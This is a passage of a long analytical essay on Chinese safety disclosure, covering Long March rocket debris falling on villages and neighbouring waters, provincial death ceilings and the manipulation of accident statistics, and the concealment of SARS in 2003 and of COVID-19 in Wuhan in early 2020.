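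No country had closed airspace for an uncontrolled reentry before, and it is hard to say who judged correctly. Wright and colleagues put the chance of a rocket body hitting an aircraft anywhere in 2023 at about 1 in 430,000. That estimate is low because they counted each rocket as one piece. A collision is unlikely, but a 300-gram fragment could destroy an airliner carrying hundreds of people.

### What NASA said and what Beijing answered

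After the 2021 reentry, NASA head Bill Nelson said that China was "failing to meet responsible standards" on debris. In July 2022 he complained in a NASA statement that China had not shared specific trajectory information. That November he accused China of taking unnecessary risks, and ESA's head, Josef Aschbacher, called that month's reentry a sign of the growing danger from unsustainable spaceflight practices, according to Science Times (2023).

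Chinese officials answered that they had done nothing unusual. Foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian told reporters that upper stages customarily burn up on reentry, Fortune (2022) reported. Uncontrolled falls were indeed common for upper stages, and about 65 percent of launches to low orbit in 2021 left a rocket body to come down that way. But the 5B's core was far larger. Muelhaupt said that the world does not deliberately launch things this big "intending them to fall wherever", and had not done so for 50 years, according to Copernical (2022).

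The two sides also disagreed about how much of the core survives. Zhao (2022), in *NASA's claims on Chinese rocket challenged*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quoted the space industry observer Yang Yuguang as saying that at least 90 percent of the rocket was thin metal casing that would burn up. The Aerospace Corporation's *REENTRY OF THE LONG MARCH 5B (CZ-5B) ROCKET STAGE CONFIRMED* (2022) gives a rule of thumb that 20 to 40 percent of a large object reaches the ground. For a 21.6-ton core, the rule of thumb implies that four to nine tons would reach the ground, while Yang's figure implies up to about two tons, which could still kill people.

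Another spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said that American experts put the chance of harm at less than one in a billion, according to Popular Science's *The chance of being hit by China's falling rocket booster*. That roughly fits the risk to one particular person, which was about 1 in 6 trillion or lower for the July 2022 core. The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to the chance of hitting anyone at all, and the core far exceeded it.

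China had a better case on disclosure than Nelson acknowledged. The China Manned Space Agency published the core's orbit daily from July 27, 2022, and the United States was tracking it anyway. In November, though, the agency still did not predict when or where the core would fall. China also said its conduct complied with international law, which seems correct, because the Liability Convention is the only binding treaty that covers the reentry of rocket stages.

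American practice was worse than NASA's criticism implied. The US Air Force waived the American debris rules for 37 of the 66 launches that companies flew for it between 2011 and 2018, because rockets that complied would have cost too much. NASA waived them seven times between 2008 and 2018, including for a 2015 Atlas V launch with estimated casualty odds of 1 in 600, which is within the range for the Long March 5B. In 2016, two refrigerator-sized tanks from a SpaceX rocket landed in Indonesia. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps a public catalog of space objects, still thinks Americans do "a rather better job" with upper stages and that China on average does worse, according to Space.com's *Huge Chinese rocket booster falling from space after launching space station module*.

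Byers and colleagues note that all the major space powers push the risk of uncontrolled reentries onto poorer countries. Many abandoned rockets orbit close to the equator, so a falling rocket is at least three times as likely to come down at the latitude of Jakarta, Dhaka or Lagos as at that of Beijing or Washington.

### Fins, nets and new drop zones

A Long March rocket first used grid fins, lattice panels that steer a falling stage, in 2019, according to the South China Morning Post's *Should we worry about space debris from Chinese rockets hitting Earth?*. Engineers have also tried steering boosters down with parachutes. Both methods shrink the drop zone, so officials have fewer people to evacuate, but the stage still lands in the countryside with its leftover fuel. The falls in Hunan and Guizhou came four and five years after grid fins were first used.

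New rockets help more, though the older ones are still flying. The new ones burn kerosene, liquid hydrogen or methane, and several fly from Wenchang, a coastal site on Hainan island that opened in 2016. In July 2026 the state industry recovered an orbital booster for the first time, when cables strung across a frame on a ship in the South China Sea caught a Long March 10B first stage. LandSpace, a private company, landed the first stage of its Zhuque-3 in August after launching from the inland northwest. Reuse gives managers a commercial reason to know exactly where a stage will come down.

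Launching over the sea also moves the drop zones into other countries' waters. On September 17, 2026, residents of Puerto Princesa, in the Philippines, heard three loud explosions as a Long March 12 flew from Hainan. The Philippine Space Agency put the expected drop zone about 25 nautical miles from the city and 19 from the Tubbataha Reefs, a protected marine park, according to the Daily Tribune's *Three explosions heard over Puerto Princesa as China launches rocket* (2026). China had issued an airspace warning, which the agency passed on. Far fewer people are in these waters than in Guizhou, but fishing crews work there.

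Upper stages have improved least. Worldwide, controlled reentries of rocket bodies outnumbered uncontrolled ones for the first time in 2024, according to *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026), which warns that China's recent launches of large satellite networks don't fit this trend. In October 2026, a metal object more than three meters wide was found in a Minnesota cornfield, and other debris was found in an oil palm plantation in Indonesian Borneo. David (2026), in *China Rocket Debris*, reports that both may have come from LandSpace's Zhuque-2E rockets, though investigators were still examining the pieces. If so, the company let stages it could not reuse fall on farms within three months of recovering a different kind of stage that it hopes to fly again.

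More launches are coming. Qianfan, a state-backed network meant to rival SpaceX's Starlink, had 108 satellites in service after its first six launches, and its operators want 1,296 in the first phase, according to Jalopnik's *Debris From Chinese Rocket Found In Minnesota Cornfield* (2026). At 18 satellites a launch, that takes 72 launches in total.

Since December 2024, the Long March 5B has launched internet satellites with an added upper stage, which seems to let the core stage fall back before reaching orbit. Uncontrolled core reentries could resume with heavy payloads such as Xuntian, a space telescope that China plans to launch on a 5B.

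### Why the fix came late

The industry does not count a stage landing in its drop zone as a fault, even if the zone contains a village. The zeroing process therefore does not apply, so engineers do not have to explain the event, reproduce it or prove a fix, and no launch is delayed because of it.

Unlike the foreign insurers of 1996, villagers in Guizhou also cannot hold up the next flight. They can only move out of the way, much as people downwind of Lop Nur could only shut their windows. Officials forbid the villagers even to publish the evidence. McDowell told Gizmodo that the Chinese "have a different level of acceptable public risk". Most of the pressure to change came from abroad and concerned the Long March 5B, which any country with good radar could track.

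Concern for payloads may have slowed the move to newer rockets and launch sites. The Long March 2C and 3B have long flight records, while new rockets often fail on their early flights, so a manager who wants a satellite to reach orbit has good reason to choose an old rocket with toxic fuel and an inland pad. Replacing rockets and launch sites is also slow and expensive for any country, so the delay doesn't necessarily imply indifference.

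Launch targets probably worsened the problem of stages falling on villages without causing it. Stages were hitting villages by 2002, long before launch rates reached current levels. No political deadline is on record for the June 2024 flight, but CASC said that China was aiming for around 100 launches that year. The flight was the 29th, which put China on pace for about 60. To meet the target, the industry could hardly stop using its inland pads.

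Schedule pressure is a more plausible explanation for the Long March 5B. China planned to finish its space station around 2022, and the first module was due to launch less than a year after debris from the rocket hit Ivory Coast in May 2020. A redesign would probably have delayed the station, but no public document shows that anyone weighed that delay against the risk, so the schedule's role is an inference. The industry had recently grounded the closely related Long March 5 for almost thirty months to fix a turbopump that threatened its payloads, yet it flew the 5B three more times without controlling where the core stage would fall.

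## Death ceilings and the reporting of industrial accidents

The rocket industry leaves harm to villagers out of its quality system, but in 2004 Beijing made officials accountable for accidental deaths in the rest of the economy. It gave every province a yearly maximum, called a death ceiling, and warned officials that exceeding it would hurt their careers. Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012, though some of that fall almost certainly came from the way officials counted.

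### How the ceilings worked

A series of well-publicized disasters had alarmed China's leadership, and in January 2004 the State Council, the country's cabinet, called for numerical safety targets. It set a goal of matching the safety records of other middle-income countries by 2020. Its Work Safety Commission set a target of cutting deaths nationwide by 2.5 percent in the first year. With the State Administration of Work Safety (SAWS), the national regulator, the commission then gave each province a ceiling for total deaths. Each province also had separate ceilings for industries such as coal mining, construction and chemicals, for road accidents and fires, and for accidents that killed three or more people.

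A death ceiling is a plan quota with an annual deadline of December 31. The provinces decided for themselves how to stay under their ceilings. They reported deaths every quarter, and the *People's Daily* printed the numbers beside the limits. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling*, a 2017 American Economic Association interview, the economist Raymond Fisman gives the example of a province with a limit of 1,300 workplace deaths. If it reported 1,301, its leaders probably would not be promoted.

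The national program put pressure on provincial leaders, who divided their totals among their cities. Some provinces added "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made the promotion of city and other local officials depend on meeting the local ceiling. Guangdong was the first, in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provincial governments had such rules by June 2015.

Beijing based each new ceiling largely on the deaths a province had reported the year before. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, estimate that a province reporting 10 percent fewer deaths could expect a ceiling about 5 or 6 percent lower the next year. Officials who made the roads much safer therefore faced a harder target the next year, which gave them an incentive to finish only a little below the limit.

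### A gap just above the line

Fisman and Wang took the quarterly figures for 2005 to 2012 from the *People's Daily* and obtained some missing numbers from SAWS. For each province, year and type of accident, they divided reported deaths by the ceiling. A ratio of 1 or less meant the province had met its target. The ratio averaged 0.94 across the 248 yearly results for total deaths.

The test relies on officials being able to influence accidents but not control the exact number of deaths. If every province counted honestly, about as many should finish just above their ceiling as just below it. The table illustrates this with two invented sets of 100 results.

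| Reported deaths ÷ ceiling | Honest counts (invented) | Adjusted counts (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 to 0.96 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.98 to 1.00 | 18 | 33 |
| 1.00 to 1.02 | 18 | 2 |
| 1.02 to 1.04 | 17 | 15 |
| 1.04 to 1.06 | 15 | 15 |

In the third column, officials who narrowly missed the target have shaved off a few deaths, while those who missed it badly have given up. The test, which the economist Justin McCrary devised, fits a line to the heights of the bars on each side of 1 and compares where the two lines meet the cutoff:

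gap = ln(height just above 1) − ln(height just below 1)

A simpler version compares only the two bars next to the cutoff. It gives ln(18/18) = 0 for the honest counts and ln(2/33) = −2.8 for the adjusted ones.

The real gap for total deaths was −2.72, meaning that results just below the ceiling were about 15 times as common as results just above it. With only 248 observations, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to more than 50, but a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand times. Fisman and Wang found a significant break in every category. The break was smallest for fires and for accidents with three or more deaths, which are harder to hide.

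At the end of September, the figures showed no such break, except for a weaker one in coal mining. Otherwise, the break appeared only in the last quarter, when officials knew how many more deaths their ceilings allowed.

Officials could have produced some of this honestly, for example by closing dangerous mines in December. Such closures would do less to reduce total deaths, because nearly 80 percent of deaths happened on the roads, and no province can stop its traffic for a month. Fisman and Wang accept that safety may also have improved. Their evidence shows that officials adjusted numbers near the limit, but not how many deaths would have occurred without the program.

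Provinces without "no safety, no promotion" rules exceeded a given ceiling about 19 percent of the time. In a before-and-after comparison, adopting the rules cut that rate by about 10 percentage points, or roughly half. The estimate is only weakly significant, and provinces chose for themselves whether to adopt the rules. City officials may have started to take safety seriously, or they may have gained the same reason as their superiors to manipulate the figures. Apart from fewer exceeded ceilings, the distribution of results barely changed, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

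### Seven days and a stomach disease

A road death counted toward the ceiling only if the victim died within seven days of the accident, according to a Chinese newspaper investigation that Fisman and Wang cite. If the victim died on the eighth day, officials recorded a natural death. Local governments therefore had a reason to pay for one week of intensive care, especially in December, but not for a second.

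Officials could also reclassify a death. In 2007 SAWS had to issue a note explaining that deaths at unlicensed firms were workplace deaths, but the note had no legal force. Fisman said in the interview, "We are not claiming that deaths went unreported." He meant that officials had found some way to fudge the numbers.

Yang, Krul and Sims (2022), in *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, collected 180 exposed coverups of Chinese coal mining accidents, involving 1,053 deaths, from official reports, court judgments and the press. In 153 of them, someone tried to hide the whole accident. In the other 27, someone reported the accident but understated the death toll, nearly always by just enough to move it down one class of severity. The thresholds are 3, 10 and 30 deaths, and a higher class brings in investigators from a higher level of government. The state-owned Babao mine in Jilin province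 reported 29 deaths after an explosion in March 2013. The true number was 36, which required an investigation by the State Council.

The worst coverups involved many people. On July 14, 2008, an explosion at the Lijiawa mine in Hebei province killed 34 miners and a rescuer. Mine officials moved the bodies, destroyed evidence and paid journalists 2.6 million yuan to keep quiet. The coverup lasted 85 days. Prosecutors charged 10 journalists and 48 officials with taking bribes. The Beijing Olympics opened 25 days after the explosion, which may have added to the pressure for silence. In reports on other coverups, investigators often mention both the cost of halting production and a sensitive political event that was approaching, such as a Party meeting.

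Owners also bought the silence of families. When three men died at the Baiyun mine in Hunan in September 2013, the owner offered 1.3 million yuan for each man. He paid one million per man at once and promised another 200,000 after a month and 100,000 after five months if nobody found out. The families declared that the men had died of a stomach disease. The official compensation standard was then about 620,000 yuan per death, so the owner was willing to pay roughly 2 million yuan extra to hide the deaths.

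Local officials took part in 30 of the 180 coverups, including four of the five that involved at least 30 deaths. Only about a quarter of the accidents came to light within two days, when rescuers are most likely to find survivors. Yang and colleagues can't estimate how common coverups are, because successful ones leave no record.

The state itself sometimes stopped collecting figures because of a political event. When Fisman and Wang asked SAWS for its figures for the third quarter of 2012, it said it had not collected any from the provinces because of the Party's national congress, which opened that November. Around that time, SAWS also stopped publishing its quarterly comparison of deaths and ceilings.

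### Whether fewer people died

The political scientists Chan and Gao made the main case for the ceilings in 2012. Local officials' careers had depended on economic growth, and the ceilings gave Beijing a second number by which to judge them. Chan and Gao argue that this led officials to pay more attention to safety, made them more likely to comply with national targets and contributed to the fall in deaths. They also link the ceilings to more dishonest reporting. Both effects are plausible, since if officials care about a target enough to falsify their results, some will also try to meet it.

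Coal mining offers the best evidence that deaths really fell. The recorded rate dropped from 3.85 deaths per million tons in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. China mined about 3.8 billion tons in 2019, which works out to about 300 deaths at the official rate and about 14,600 at the 2001 rate. If the whole improvement were fake, mine owners would have hidden more than 14,000 deaths in 2019 alone. The coverups that Yang and colleagues found involved about a thousand deaths over nearly two decades. Even if ten times as many were never exposed, mines must have become much safer.

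The ceilings may explain only part of the fall in mining deaths. The government was also closing small mines, some of which had death rates almost ten times those of large state mines. It merged others into larger companies from 2006 and tightened licensing. No study has convincingly separated the effects of these measures from those of the ceilings.

Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, tried to isolate the effect of the ceilings using records of 13,350 accidents between July 2000 and December 2005. Liu compared changes in recorded deaths after 2004 between provinces exposed to the new incentive and a control group. In the exposed provinces, recorded deaths fell by 33.8 percent and accidents by 29.4 percent relative to the control group. The fall came entirely from sectors where officials could not easily check on one another. Road deaths showed no clear change, while deaths in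 all other sectors fell by about 42 percent.

Liu sees this as a sign that officials hid deaths where they could. But the same pattern would appear if the ceilings worked, because inspectors can shut a mine in a day, whereas making roads safer takes years. Liu's death count for each province is also lower than Fisman and Wang's in 2005, the one year that both datasets cover, and an analysis by month instead of by year gave mixed results. If officials had been reporting three-death accidents as two-death ones to avoid the higher class, the number of two-death accidents should have risen. There is no sign that it did, which slightly supports the view that the ceilings worked, though owners could have hidden small accidents completely.

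China Labour Bulletin's *Work safety* (2021) called China "undeniably a safer place to work" than ten years earlier. The Bulletin, a Hong Kong labor rights group that kept its own map of workplace accidents, had no reason to flatter the government. *Work safety* also noted that, by official figures, about 75 people a day still died in work accidents in 2020. The group's closure in June 2025 removed one of the few outside checks on those figures.

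### Companies with friends in government

A death ceiling that officials take seriously should matter most where personal ties had been protecting dangerous employers. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied publicly listed companies from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if any of its top executives had held a senior government post. Connected companies had two to three times as many workplace deaths per employee as the others.

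The gap also appeared within single companies when connected executives arrived or left, so it does not simply reflect the kinds of business that hire former officials. Connected companies seem to have escaped inspection. None appeared in a public report of a major safety audit, compared with just under 5 percent of similar unconnected companies. They lost this protection when people died, and in years with a fatal accident they had the same rate of reported violations as unconnected companies. Their share prices fell by up to 9 percent relative to those of unconnected companies in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, and their higher profits disappeared within a year.

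In provinces with "no safety, no promotion" rules, death rates were lower, mainly at the connected companies. An official whose own promotion was at risk had less reason to do a former colleague a favor. This pattern is better evidence of real improvement than the provincial totals, but it is only suggestive, as Fisman and Wang acknowledge, because neither the rules nor the connections were randomly assigned.

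### Tianjin and Xiangshui

A count of deaths can miss a fall in the number of accidents. According to government figures, chemical accidents in China fell 27 percent, from 226 in 2016 to 164 in 2019, while deaths rose from 234 to 274 because of a single explosion.

On March 21, 2019, an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui county, Jiangsu province, killed 78 people. The plant had illegally stored nitrated waste for years, until the waste heated up and caught fire. Inspectors had listed 13 safety problems there in early 2018. Neither the illegal storage nor the safety problems had added to Jiangsu's death total before the explosion, so the death ceiling gave officials no warning and little reason to act.

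On August 12, 2015, a warehouse holding thousands of tons of hazardous chemicals exploded in Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, and left 173 people dead or missing, most of them firefighters. Apartment buildings stood about 600 meters away, though the rules required at least 1,000. The warehouse company had operated for months without a license to handle such goods. One of its owners, the son of a former port police chief, told the state news agency that he had used his connections to obtain approvals.

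Death counts are a good measure of frequent accidents but a poor measure of rare catastrophes. A province with a thousand road deaths a year has enough of them to show a trend. A site with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 100 people adds one death a year on average, but it will most likely add none during an official's term. Inspectors have to check the hazard itself, such as how many tons a warehouse holds and how far it is from the nearest homes.

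### Rules and penalties in 2025 and 2026

An amendment to China's Criminal Law that took effect in March 2021 made certain dangerous acts a crime even if no accident follows, including disabling an alarm, falsifying monitoring data and continuing work after being ordered to stop because of a major hazard. The maximum sentence is one year in prison. A safety campaign that runs from 2024 through 2026 directs officials to find and remove major hazards, and a new law on hazardous chemicals took effect in May 2026.

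China created the crime of concealing an accident in 2006. Anyone with a duty to report who hides or lies about an accident faces up to three years in prison if this hampers the rescue, and up to seven in the worst cases. Under the 2021 version of the Work Safety Law, a company head who conceals an accident can be fined 60 to 100 percent of a year's income. Regulators can also fine the company between 300,000 and 20 million yuan for the accident, and may multiply that fine by up to five in especially serious cases.

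Yang and colleagues consider the penalties lenient in practice, since only 11 percent of the 80 official reports they examined led to closure or a halt in production. Their judgment seems a little harsh, because 61 percent of the cases went to prosecutors or the courts. Detection is weaker than punishment, because local safety bureaus have depended on local governments for their budgets, and those governments are held accountable for the deaths that the bureaus report.

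## Disclosure of SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in early 2020

China's disease control centers, like its local safety bureaus, depend on governments that are embarrassed by bad news. When officials stay quiet about an infection, it keeps spreading. In 2003 officials concealed an epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia. The government then built an electronic network to send hospital reports directly to Beijing. When a related virus appeared in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, in December 2019, local officials kept the first cases out of the network.

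The political dates in both outbreaks were the "two sessions", the annual meetings of the legislature and an advisory body; no production target was at stake. Cities hold their sessions in the weeks around New Year, provinces follow, and the national sessions open in Beijing in March. Editors know they are expected to publish good news during this period.

### Guangdong's state secret

The earliest known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong, on November 16, 2002. In December a patient in another Guangdong city infected several of the staff who treated him. Experts from Beijing and the province investigated in January, and on January 27 they finished a report that they marked top secret. Nobody with clearance to open it was available for three days. The province then sent hospitals a bulletin as many of their staff were leaving for the Chinese New Year holiday.

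Regulations treated an outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry announced it. *Beyond pilotitis*, a study of digital health systems, adds that the legal list of reportable diseases was so narrow that local governments did not have to report atypical pneumonia, as doctors then called SARS. Guangdong residents learned of the disease from text messages about a "fatal flu" that spread from February 8. On February 11 the province admitted to 305 cases and five deaths and said the outbreak was under control. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangzhou checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

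Press restrictions returned in late February, before the National People's Congress met from March 5 to 18 to install a new president and premier. On March 15, the day Hu Jintao became president, the World Health Organization (WHO) called SARS a worldwide health threat. On April 3 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases and three deaths and that China was safe to visit.

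Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew the figures were false. On April 4 he wrote to two television stations that one military hospital in Beijing had 60 SARS patients and seven deaths, and that officials had told hospital leaders in March to keep quiet about the disease so that the congress could meet in stable conditions. The stations did not broadcast his letter, but *Time* magazine published its contents on April 8. The Party's top leaders met about SARS on April 17 and dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing on April 20. The city's count jumped from 37 cases to 339. The epidemic ended that summer, after killing 349 people in mainland China and costing it more than 200 billion yuan, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* (2020).

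The congress probably prolonged the concealment, but it can't have started it, because Guangdong had already classified information about the disease as secret in January. The minister was still giving false figures two weeks after the congress ended.

### A line from the ward to Beijing

China had collected disease reports since the 1950s, at first by post. Monthly totals passed from county to city to province and took 30 to 40 days to reach the ministry, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Computers later sped this up, but the data still went through every level, and an official at any level could hold it back.

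On January 1, 2004, the government replaced the chain with a web-based system. Doctors had to report any listed disease they diagnosed, and the hospital entered the patient's details into a form, normally within 24 hours. The district, city and provincial disease control centers could see the record, as could the national center in Beijing, the China CDC, where a team monitored the entries around the clock. Local centers checked the data, but hospitals did not need a local leader's permission to send it. Hospitals could also report patients whose disease had not been identified, entering those who did not respond to the usual treatment as "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause), a category meant to help detect the next SARS.

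By the end of 2006, the network reached every disease control center, 95 percent of medical institutions at county level and above, and 70 percent of rural health centers, according to *Early Warning of Infectious Diseases in Hospitals*. Officials claimed that fewer than 0.8 percent of cases went unreported. That figure covered illnesses that doctors had already diagnosed, so it showed little about how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

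The system did help in several outbreaks. During the H7N9 bird flu outbreak in 2013, hospitals had to report each case within two hours of confirming it. In November 2019 the authorities announced a pneumonic plague outbreak after only two cases. De Sapio (2016), in *Structuring Crisis*, argued that the emergency institutions China had built since 2003 were giving central leaders better information. But these outbreaks were easier tests than a new SARS would be. H7N9 rarely spread between people. Doctors in Beijing diagnosed the two plague patients, who came from Inner Mongolia, so no provincial official could withhold the news.

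The reform had changed the route the data took, but the people who entered it still had the same superiors. Each local disease control center still reported to the health commission of its own district, city or province, and the commissions answered to local leaders. A New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald in 2020, found that hospitals had often come to defer to local health authorities about troublesome infections, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders.

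In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in a drill in which a traveler arrived from abroad with a fever. No Chinese mayor would have had a reason to hide such a case, and nobody seems to have practiced for an outbreak that local officials did have a reason to hide. In early December a deputy director of Hubei's disease control center told staff to make the province "number one nationwide" in the quality of its disease data.

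### December in Wuhan

By then people in Wuhan were already falling ill. On December 24 doctors sent a sample from a patient with stubborn pneumonia to a private laboratory. On December 27 Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor, told her hospital about three members of one family whose lung scans looked alike, and the hospital told the district disease control center. Two days later she reported four more patients, all workers at the Huanan Seafood Market. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response says in its report, *COVID-19* (2021), that the mother in the family had been to the market but her husband and son had not. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, says that none of the three had. On either account, the family was an early sign that people were infecting one another.

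By December 30, 2019, local disease control offices had counted 25 cases, but none was in the national reporting system. Gao Fu, the director of the China CDC, had said in March that the system would prevent another SARS. On the evening of December 30, he saw two internal notices from Wuhan's health commission in a group chat. He telephoned the city's disease control center, learned that the case count was far above the reporting threshold, and alerted the National Health Commission, the health ministry's successor. Dali Yang describes these events in *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19. Here's the story* (Good Authority, 2020).

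One of the notices forbade anyone to release treatment information without approval. The same day, Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report on one of her patients. She circled the words "SARS coronavirus" in red and sent a photograph to a former classmate. The photograph reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, who warned his own classmates in a private chat. Officials reprimanded him within hours, and days later the police made him sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. Huang's *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* states that police reports mentioned eight people disciplined for spreading rumors, all of them health workers. Ai told the Chinese magazine *People* that her hospital had rebuked her with unprecedented severity. Censors had the interview deleted within three hours.

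The city made its first public announcement on December 31, after Beijing ordered it to. It reported 27 cases and no obvious spread between people. *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarizes the government's own chronology, according to which the city also advised residents to wear masks and avoid crowds. Residents did not know that doctors suspected a relative of SARS.

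### Two weeks with no new cases

Some cases finally entered the national system on January 3. From that day, Wuhan's health commission counted only patients who had visited the market or been in close contact with another patient. China Youth Daily reported that one emergency department head was told the reporting criteria orally at a meeting after the New Year holiday. According to the health news outlet Badian Jianwen, another hospital, 200 meters from the market, found infected staff and inpatients in early January but did not report them because they had no link to the market.

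Officials also controlled individual case reports. A district official told the doctor in charge of reporting at Wuhan Central Hospital to wait for instructions from above. Huang cites a report in the magazine Caixin that on January 9 provincial officials deleted two cases another hospital had filed. From January 12, a hospital could report a case only after city and provincial experts had confirmed it and the provincial health commission had approved. Huang writes that the direct reporting system stopped functioning on January 10 and did not resume until January 24.

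The table, based mainly on Huang's chronology, compares what officials told the public with events at the time. Wuhan held its political meetings from January 6 to 10, and Hubei held its provincial meetings from January 11 to 17.

| Date | What officials told the public | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 | 27 cases, "preventable and controllable" | A later review found 104 cases and 15 deaths in December |
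| January 5 | 59 cases | A Shanghai laboratory told Beijing it had found a SARS-like coronavirus |
| January 6 to 10 | No bulletins | Doctors at two hospitals caught the virus |
| January 11 | 41 cases, one death, no new cases since January 3, no infected health workers | Seven health workers had caught it since January 1 |
| January 12 to 16 | No new cases, a second death | Researchers in London estimated that 1,723 people had symptoms by January 12 |
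| January 18 | Four new cases | 40,000 families gathered for a New Year banquet |
| January 20 | The virus spreads between people | More than 3,000 people were already infected |

The total fell from 59 to 41 because the city began counting only laboratory-confirmed cases. If the London estimate was right, about 40 people had symptoms for every case the city acknowledged.

### The genome and the woman in Thailand

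Chinese scientists worked much faster in 2020 than in 2003, when they took more than four months to identify the cause of SARS. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the new virus by January 2. The Shanghai laboratory submitted a complete sequence to an open database on January 5, and it became public on January 11. The authorities later ordered the laboratory to close for "rectification". The Associated Press found that the delay of more than a week frustrated WHO officials, while the organization publicly praised China for its speed.

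On January 13 Thailand confirmed that a woman from Wuhan had the virus. She had not been to the Huanan market, so she would probably not have met Wuhan's definition of a case. The next day Ma Xiaowei, head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), which describes documents the Associated Press obtained, reports that he called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS. The commission told provinces to prepare for a pandemic while telling the public that the risk was low.

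A new group of experts arrived in Wuhan on January 18. It included Zhong Nanshan, who had helped identify SARS, and Yuen Kwok-yung, a Hong Kong professor whose hospital in Shenzhen had just found an infected family, only some of whom had visited Wuhan. Local doctors answered the visitors from a script. Zhong kept asking and learned that one patient had infected 14 health workers at a single hospital. He announced on national television on January 20 that the virus spread between people. The government locked down Wuhan on January 23, after five million people had left the city.

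### Meetings, Beijing or an unfamiliar disease

The case against Wuhan's officials is based largely on timing. Bulletins stopped as the city's meetings opened, and new cases reappeared the day after the provincial meetings closed. But Beijing gave Hubei test kits and published national diagnostic criteria on January 16, and either step would have raised the count that week anyway. Officials' handling of individual reports is better evidence, because a shortage of test kits does not explain why someone deleted two cases or coached doctors before a visit.

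The silencing of doctors also began on December 30, a week before any meeting. Wuhan had just hosted the World Military Games, and its leaders wanted investment. In *Dali Yang*, Yang told the journalist Andrew Peaple (2024) that officials needed no explicit order, since everyone may have understood that bad news should wait. Cheng (2026) reviews Yang's book on the outbreak in *Wuhan* and endorses its finding that rigid evaluation of cadres and the priority given to stability created a "climate of silence". The meetings seem to have strengthened an existing habit of holding back bad news.

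Central authorities also kept secrets. On January 3 the National Health Commission ordered laboratories to hand over their virus samples to designated facilities or destroy them. A leaked list of propaganda instructions, whose origin is unclear, includes a January 4 order not to link the outbreak to SARS. Xi Jinping later said that he had given instructions on the outbreak to the Party's top leaders on January 7. Huang infers, partly from leaked information, that Xi wanted the outbreak contained without spoiling the New Year holiday. The evidence is firmer for the six days after the January 14 teleconference, when Beijing itself decided to stay silent.

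China's foreign ministry calls allegations of a cover-up "groundless" and says that China informed the WHO immediately, Dawn reported. The WHO's Beijing office learned of the outbreak on December 31 from Wuhan's public bulletin. Huang takes the central government's dismissal of only Hubei officials as a sign that they were largely responsible, but this is weak evidence because the central government chose whom to dismiss. Swaine (2020), a specialist on Chinese security policy, faults both central and local officials for the initial reporting.

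The Independent Panel stresses how little anyone knew. Evidence of human-to-human transmission was "not definitive" in December, and it was flu season. Shao Yiming, a virologist at the China CDC, said that Wuhan's leaders seem to have expected the outbreak to fade as bird flu had. Some leading experts feared that a broader case definition would mean testing too many people.

Honest uncertainty could explain the first narrow case definition, but using that definition then led officials to miss the evidence that it was too narrow. Two later studies linked only 55 to 66 percent of early confirmed cases to the market. Because the definition mainly covered people who had been to the market, it was bound to identify fewer and fewer cases after the market closed on January 1, and officials could take the falling count as proof that they had been right. Uncertainty can't explain why police treated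 a doctor's private warning as an offense. If Wuhan's leaders were unsure whether the disease was spreading, they had good reason to want doctors' reports.

Chinese economists disagree about the remedy. Xu Chenggang blames extreme centralization, which gives officials at every level a reason to conceal. Hua Sheng and colleagues blame local control of the reporting system and want Beijing to run it directly. In their model, the case for central control is stronger when an outbreak does more harm elsewhere and when local leaders face a heavier administrative penalty for having one. Clear laws with heavy penalties for concealment favor local control, but they deter less when outbreaks are rare, since an official may never expect to face one. Both diagnoses fit Wuhan, where leaders depended on superiors for their careers and also controlled the reports those superiors would see. Beijing's own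 six days of silence suggest that central control would reduce the temptation to conceal but also shift some of it to Beijing.

Technical explanations are weaker. *Early Warning of Infectious Diseases in Hospitals* faults the network for lacking active alerts, but China had been running an automated alert system since the mid-2000s. Software can't flag patients whom nobody has entered, and a database of AI incidents would have the same limitation.

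### What three weeks cost

Modelers have estimated how many infections earlier action would have prevented. The New York Times cites figures of two thirds for acting one week earlier and 95 percent for three weeks, and Huang cites 86 percent for two. These are roughly what one would expect if cases tripled every week:

share avoided = 1 − 1/3^*w*

Here *w* is the number of weeks gained. The formula gives 67, 89 and 96 percent. On the same assumption, infections grew about 2.6-fold during Beijing's six days of silence.

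These estimates assume that the government would have taken its late-January measures earlier, but few governments would close a city of more than ten million people over a few dozen cases. Dali Yang makes the more modest claim that the word "SARS" alone would have led residents to wear masks and keep their distance. That seems likely in a country that remembered 2003. The benefit abroad is less certain. Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced traveler screening by January 1, but the Independent Panel calls February 2020 a "lost month" in which most governments waited despite having been warned.

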